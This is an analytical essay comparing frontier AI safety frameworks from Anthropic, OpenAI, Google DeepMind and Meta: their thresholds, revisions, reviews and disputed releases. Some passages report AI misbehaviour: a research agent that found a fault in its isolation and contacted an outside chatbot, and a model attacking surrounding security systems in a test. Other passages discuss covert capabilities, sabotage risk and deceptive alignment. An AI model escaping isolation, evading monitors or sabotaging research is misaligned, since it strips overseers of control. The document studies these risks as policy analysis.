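The new model would need a full set of tests, although its training compute was still below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an illustrative pace of progress in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold rise in effective compute. At that pace a fourfold rise takes:

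log 4 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

The six-month rule would therefore often have applied first. It also accounted for models such as DeepSeek's R1, which gained a lot of ability from post-training that added fairly little to total compute.

The 2023 version also included a safety margin. Its tests were meant to trigger while a model would still need six times its effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. If a model narrowly avoided triggering them, a successor with four times its effective compute would still be a factor of 1.5 short of that ability when Anthropic tested it. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right margin. It had also found that its tests in one field were never explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin.

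In the laws discussed earlier, compute determines a developer's duties. Anthropic used it only to decide when to test a model, and chose safeguards based on the results. A mistake in the compute estimate might cause an unnecessary round of tests or delay a necessary one, but it wouldn't by itself put a model in the wrong category. Effective compute is also much easier for a developer to use than for a regulator, because the developer knows its own training methods and only has to compare a model with a recent predecessor. Outsiders would need the same information to check the comparison.

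Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and appears to still be in force, has no fourfold trigger. Anthropic must publish a "Risk Report" on its models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had clearly ruled out that any earlier model was above the weapons threshold, but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4. It had not concluded that Opus 4 was above the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

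The best-known evidence came from a trial described in the two models' system card, Anthropic's report on their safety tests. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use only the internet, while other participants also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Plans scored an average of 25 percent in the control group, 42 percent with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated the improvement, or "uplift", as 1.7-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4.

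Opus 4 helped people in the trial write better plans, but the threshold concerns "significant" help with a real weapon, and somebody has to decide how much uplift is significant. The trial didn't test whether anyone could have carried out their plan in a laboratory. The uplift ratio also depends heavily on how well people do without the model. Because the control group scored 25 percent, even a perfect score with Claude would have been only a fourfold uplift.

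The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time gave little guidance on such an uncertain case. The company could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had crossed one, provided it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need anything stronger. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough from the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had crossed it.

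Anthropic had described its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. Classifiers would check users' requests and the model's answers in real time, and slower systems would look for misuse that the classifiers had missed. Staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks, and vetted users with legitimate needs could get exemptions. To protect the weights, the company planned to require more than one person to approve access, and it would place fake weights on its systems to catch intruders.

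The ASL-3 label does not guarantee that all the required safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company retroactively changed its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

### Why "cannot rule out" is different from "has crossed"

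Most tests of dangerous abilities are easier than the real task. A low score can therefore be good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is above. A model that can't help someone write a plausible plan for a weapon probably can't help them build one, but a model that does help with the plan may still be useless when an experiment fails.

Once models do well on such a test, the test is "saturated" and can't rule anything out. The developer can then build a harder test, rely on people's judgement, or apply the safeguards without settling the question. Anthropic chose the last option for Opus 4. As with the EU's presumption for models above 10^25 operations, the developer has to show that a model doesn't belong in the stricter category, but Anthropic judges its own evidence.

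The same problem arose with AI research. In 2025 the policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, containing much the same analysis that the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. It had promised such reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

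According to the same blog commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. Outside Anthropic, researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk, report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

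A threshold is no longer useful for separating models when nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. If Anthropic can't rule out a dangerous ability in Opus 4, it will struggle even more to rule it out in a better successor, so every later model of similar or greater ability gets the same safeguards. This is reasonable when a company can afford them. Caution is much harder when the next safeguards would be very expensive, such as security strong enough to stop a major government. The company then has a strong reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold, and subjective assessments make that conclusion easier to justify.

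### What Anthropic changed, and why

The October 2024 revision stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' safety policies, called the revision a step backwards because the new thresholds were less precise. Vague thresholds are harder to break, but precise ones would also have been of little use if they relied on tests where models already scored near the maximum.

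The same revision made autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. In 2023 this ability had automatically triggered ASL-3, but Anthropic no longer thought the level of ability it had first chosen was dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

Anthropic also reported how well it had followed the original policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The company considered the risk minimal in each case. It responded to the delay partly by extending the testing interval for post-training improvements from three months to six, arguing that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests.

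In March 2025 Anthropic added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. It also dropped its commitment to define evaluations for the next safety level before building a model at the current one. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels, and said it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a fair criticism of the biosafety analogy, but the change left the company free to reach ASL-3 without having defined the evaluations for ASL-4.

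Anthropic made the most disputed change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The security standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic broadened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. After the change, it could meet the standard even if it could not stop such an employee from stealing a model.

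Anthropic argued that the weapons threshold was about many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak that worked on everything than from theft. It said few employees could steal the weights, so employee theft added little to the risk. For the AI research threshold, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which protecting the weights does not prevent.

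Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its own requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Anthropic's reasons may be right, but they would have applied equally when it revised the policy in March. The argument about theft is also incomplete, because a thief could publish stolen weights and give many people access to a model without safeguards.

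### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) completely rewrote the earlier policy. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. For example, it recommends that a developer whose models could automate AI research should be able to protect those models from the strongest attackers. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research but doesn't guarantee that level of protection.

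Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, they would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also said it had found lists of specific controls for future models too rigid. It still uses ASLs to describe its current safeguards, but for future thresholds it calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained.

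Nathan Calvin of Encode, who also criticised Anthropic's draft bill, objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filtering of biology questions.

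Anthropic still promises to delay if it is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies, and an outsider would find it even harder to show that the company had broken either promise.

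Calvin also complained about Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said was weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and had no binding rules on models used inside the company. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. A breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not breach the framework that California enforces.

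Version 3.4 also has a different list of thresholds. It covers chemical and biological weapons but no longer covers radiological or nuclear ones. It also no longer has a threshold for automating entry-level research, but it has a new one for models with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage. The remaining threshold for AI research has changed more often than any other.

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research |
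|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None, apart from the one for autonomous replication |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, but explicitly of progress in AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
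| 3.4, July 2026 | Doubling the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI |

A model can also meet the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other criterion, "doubling" means making two years' progress in one year. If effective compute would normally rise ninefold in a year, it would have to rise 81-fold (9 × 9) instead.

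The July revision clarified that AI tools do not meet the threshold if they only restore an earlier rate of progress. Suppose that progress without AI help had slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and that AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace, achieving two years of threefold progress in one (3 × 3 = 9), but progress would be no faster than before the slowdown. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might continue. The rule fits that aim, but it means that AI could account for half of the field's progress without crossing the threshold.

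On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's amended share prospectus, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

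The distinction could affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review. The policy requires one when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. It is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable when Anthropic bases its decision on future models.

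### METR's October 2026 review

Outside reviewers can check some of these judgements. On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), about the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. Anthropic had rated this risk "low" as of July, up from "very low" in its previous report.

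The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because they trusted the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good values. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating with several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. METR agrees mostly because the models' abilities are limited, and this reason will weaken as the models improve. Anthropic also lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise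 more often when they are being tested, than it believes.

METR could not investigate these questions itself. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the report's reasoning supported its conclusion, but they did not run their own tests of the models or safeguards. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

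Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing. They made minor changes after its feedback but say they changed none of their conclusions. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had supplied material besides its drafts.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although the public saw less of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several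 plausible interpretations, so even publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. With the additional access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that conclusion on 5 November, five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of the models it expected to build next.

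## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's capability levels

OpenAI also chooses safeguards by testing what a model can do, but it sets a separate level for each kind of danger, so the same model can be at one level in biology and another in cybersecurity. It published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Neither company uses a compute threshold to set a model's level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document about complying with California and EU law, states that the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal thresholds.

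### What "High" and "Critical" mean

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI tracks these because each could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is far higher than the one in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

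A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, it would have to meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. A model has Critical capability if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger, such as by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A model also reaches Critical in biology if it could use connected tools and equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help.

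| Category | Required at High | Required at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | As for biology, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Halt, as above |
| AI self-improvement | Strong security | Halt, as above |

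At the High level, OpenAI needs security controls during development, since a thief can steal a model before its release. It doesn't need safeguards against misuse until it is ready to release the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that a model causes on its own initiative. OpenAI's reason is that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get around the company's monitoring. A model that does much of OpenAI's research could also sabotage that research, but OpenAI requires only better security when a model reaches High capability in self-improvement.

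OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is also very high. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by sustaining for several months a pace at which a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires the pace to double, measured against a different baseline, so the same speed-up could meet one company's threshold and not the other's.

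OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to every frontier model it plans to release and to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. The framework also covers distilled models whose capabilities improve unexpectedly, and these models can fall below the compute thresholds in law. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

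### From a described ability to a test result

To judge whether a model meets one of these definitions, OpenAI first runs automated evaluations. For each one, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. Because a determined attacker might get round a model's refusals, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It also gives that version the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do.

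OpenAI (2026) reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One way to meet it is to find "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't know about, in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested for this.

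Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. The score was weak evidence because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, while writing far less text. During the test, it also found and used two zero-day flaws.

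Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

The expert tests closely match the wording of the threshold and are much better evidence than the perfect benchmark score. The match is incomplete, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" systems. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on all the evidence together, and does not say how many systems or what score would have been enough. Another developer could run the same tests on its own model and still not know which level OpenAI would give it.

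### The first High models

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had already announced stronger safeguards and more testing in June 2025 because its models were approaching that level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

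OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, again because it could not rule the capability out. Anthropic had used the same reasoning when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. The High label therefore shows which safeguards a model received, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could do.

Astra began the same way. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had met the Critical threshold, a much stronger finding than it had made about either of the first High models.

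### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's 2023 framework also had "low" and "medium" levels. The company dropped them in April 2025 because they played no practical part in its decisions. It also set five conditions for tracking a danger. The route to harm must be plausible, tests must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, not already possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

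OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories because it did not meet these conditions. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

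The conditions suit a biological attack much better than propaganda, which tends to do its damage gradually through many small effects. Excluding persuasion follows fairly directly from the choice of those conditions, and doesn't show that the danger is small. OpenAI has had to return to the subject because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to examine harmful manipulation. The company does this in its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) presents as separate from the Preparedness Framework.

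OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", meaning that it studies them without setting High and Critical levels. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that obtaining fissile material is a major obstacle. It also split the old "model autonomy" category, making self-improvement a tracked category and a model's ability to survive and copy itself a research category.

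The most contested addition lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The argument is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

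These are real limits, and the announcement should tell outsiders if OpenAI uses the clause. But it is easy to be "more protective" than a company with almost no safeguards. The main protection is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. A series of small reductions by different companies could also leave them all with weak safeguards, even if each could argue that its step added little risk.

### Astra and the promise to halt

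The framework's strictest commitment is to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not appear to have done so by August 2026, when these provisions became relevant in practice.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

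Fortune (2026) linked the pause to the commitment about Critical models and called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety concerns. In September, OpenAI gave a different emphasis, saying it had paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to strengthen its training systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical, and released the model on 3 September.

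It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise. The framework requires a halt only until the company has *specified* the safeguards. OpenAI was writing new requirements throughout August and had no firm finding that Astra was Critical until September. On this reading, a partial pause was enough. But some development continued while OpenAI was still working out the safeguards, and the framework calls for extra safeguards even when a model is only forecast to reach Critical. A revised framework with a published Critical standard would have made the answer much clearer.

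OpenAI described the safeguards it relied on for the release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and investigations of suspicious accounts are meant to catch much of what the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

Another test measured whether models given a hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did, even though Astra has the higher capability level. A capability level measures how much harm a model could do, so OpenAI needs separate evidence about what the model is likely to do.

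### Controls that depend on the stage of development

OpenAI has since added controls that depend less on High and Critical. In August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its own products. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it watched.

In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, regardless of the model's capability level.

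OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on training to make a model behave. It trains frontier models without internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

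A September incident showed why speed matters. A research agent found a fault in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

A model in internal deployment can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and staff messages. OpenAI treats the move to this stage as a major change in risk and tests the model's alignment first. Under the 2025 framework, safeguards against misalignment before internal use depended on whether the model had High capability in cybersecurity. The stage-based controls apply regardless of that finding, so a mistake about the level does less harm. The levels still matter for release and for the promise to halt.

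### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" (CCLs). The company works out how a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each CCL at the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

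A model could pass a CCL between two rounds of testing, so Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each one. Suppose that a score of 80 on some test would mean that a model had reached the CCL, that scores rise by 5 points a month, and that Google tests every three months. The alert threshold should be no higher than:

80 − (3 × 5) = 65

If progress doubled to 10 points a month, Google would have to lower the alert threshold to 50 or test more often. The framework provides for both. Google can also base its actual alert thresholds on expert judgement and other evidence, so they need not be single scores.

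Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, although Google concluded that it had not reached the critical capability level (CCL). Google thought a later version might reach it within months, so it began a response plan with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. The warning was meant to give Google time to prepare for a more dangerous successor, and it didn't prevent the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

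Under the current framework, a response plan can also include moving the alert threshold if Google decides the model is still far from the CCL. That is sensible if the original margin was too wide, but it lets the company respond to a warning by delaying the next one. Google does not have to publish the new threshold or get outside approval for it.

A model that reaches a critical capability level (CCL) for misuse needs a "safety case", a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google's internal reviewers must accept the safety case before a general release. They can consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. This resembles OpenAI's clause about competitors, but Google does not promise to announce such a decision or to remain more protective than the competitor.

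### Four versions in two years

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research as the framework's original subjects. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions of critical capability levels (CCLs) to focus on the most serious threats and added a CCL for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

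The April 2026 version added "Tracked Capability Levels" (TCLs) for significant but not severe harm. A model at the CBRN TCL needs safeguards and a risk assessment, but no safety case. A model reaches the other TCL when it is good enough at understanding its situation and avoiding basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google therefore doesn't have to prove that a model could undermine human control before applying safeguards.

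The same update raised the recommended security for the misuse CCLs to a level meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the changes, considers them improvements but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement.

Google's glossary borrows the terms "significant generality" and "high-impact capabilities" from the EU's AI Act. But it describes frontier models as ones whose general capabilities are close to or above those of *other Google models*, whereas the Act's comparison covers models from any company. If Google fell behind its competitors, its best model would still be a frontier model under Google's framework.

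### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI and Google use "critical" differently, so their level names are misleading to compare. Critical is OpenAI's upper level, while Google's Critical Capability Level in biology is closer to OpenAI's High level.

| Biology | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google: CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Biological, chemical | Mainly biological | Biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear |
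| Who gets help | Novices with basic technical training | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | People or groups with low to medium resources |
| What they can do | Create known threats | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; or the model makes a regulated or new one itself | Do better in Google's "reference scenarios" |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | No generative AI |
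| Harm required by the test | None stated | Comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens, for the expert route | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's High level concerns the user's skill, while Google's CCL concerns the user's resources. Suppose a model helps a trained biologist with little money make a known pathogen but is useless to novices. It doesn't reach High, because the biologist isn't a novice. It doesn't reach OpenAI's Critical level either, because the pathogen isn't new and a human does the laboratory work. It could still reach Google's CCL if the help it gives the biologist adds enough expected harm.

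The fixed baselines are a strength of both policies. If each company compared a new model with last year's chatbots, small improvements could add up to a large increase in danger without any one model appearing to add much.

| Cybersecurity | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google: Cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels; or devises and carries out new attack strategies | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks |
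| Targets | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | Many hardened critical systems, for exploits; hardened targets, for strategies | Not specified |
| Human involvement | Automated in the examples given | None for exploits; a high-level goal for strategies | Not specified |
| Harm required by the test | None stated | None stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's cyber levels describe tasks, so a tester can set up a hardened system and see whether the model breaks in. Google's CCL requires a further estimate of what would happen in the world. For one type of attack, the added expected harm is:

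ΔH = (p₁ − p₀) × h

Here p₀ and p₁ are the yearly probabilities of the attack without and with the model, and h is the damage it would do. Suppose a model raises the chance of a $300 billion attack from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent a year. The added expected harm is 0.002 × $300 billion, or $600 million a year. The attack itself would be severe by OpenAI's definition, but the added expected harm is much smaller. Google gives no dollar figure for "severe scale" and doesn't explain whether the attack's damage or the added expected harm has to reach it.

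Google's approach accounts for defences. If software companies can repair flaws as fast as a model finds them, the model may add little expected harm, although it could still meet OpenAI's definition of High. But Google's assessment depends on guesses about attackers and defenders, which would be much harder for outsiders to check than a successful break-in.

The two companies' levels also have different consequences. A model like Astra, at OpenAI's Critical level, triggers OpenAI's commitment to halt development. If Google had a model with the same hacking ability and decided that it had reached the cyber CCL, Google's policy would require adequate security for the weights, but it would require safeguards against misuse only before external release. Google could continue developing the model and using it internally, subject to any separate findings about AI research or loss of control.

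### Meta's outcome-based thresholds

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, one of twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, started from catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected large company or the spread of known biological weapons to people with limited skills. Meta then worked out how a model might contribute to them. A model was High risk if it gave significant help towards one of these scenarios without making it possible, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, the model was Critical and Meta had to stop developing it. The word "uniquely" makes this test depend on what else is available. If a competitor had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model might not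 be Critical, whereas under OpenAI's High level in biology it would still be compared with the tools of 2021.

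## Releases whose classification was disputed

A single word in a policy, such as Meta's "uniquely", can matter a great deal. Between March 2025 and February 2026, critics accused Google, OpenAI and xAI of releasing four models without the safety reports or safeguards they should have had. The dispute over GPT-4.1 was about the meaning of "frontier", and the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what counts as a deployment. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about whether a safeguard depended on one condition or two. The Grok 4 case was simpler because there was hardly any rule to interpret.

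### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The next day, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would "continue to publish" the results of its dangerous-capability tests "with each frontier model release". It named GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 among the models whose results it had already published.

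AI researchers criticised the missing report, and OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model* quotes Johannes Heidecke, who ran OpenAI's safety systems, explaining why. He said that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with a model and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", so its safety issues differed from those of frontier models.

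OpenAI's framework gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models, but its passage on which models it covers does not define the term. The company's past practice is a better guide to which models count. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, with o1 and o3-mini at their high settings.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
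| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| OpenAI published test results for the release | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GPT-4o's classification is easy to explain, since the model was near the frontier when OpenAI released it in 2024, but GPT-4.5's is harder. GPT-4.5 came out a few weeks before GPT-4.1 and trailed o1 and o3-mini on all three tests, yet OpenAI counted it as a frontier release, so being weaker than the company's best reasoning model can't have been enough to exclude a release. A criterion based on training compute might separate GPT-4.5 from GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.5 was unusually large, but Heidecke didn't give that reason.

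The comparison with o3 also came late, because o3 was not yet public when GPT-4.1 came out. According to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, those models were the first that OpenAI launched under its new framework, which is dated 15 April.

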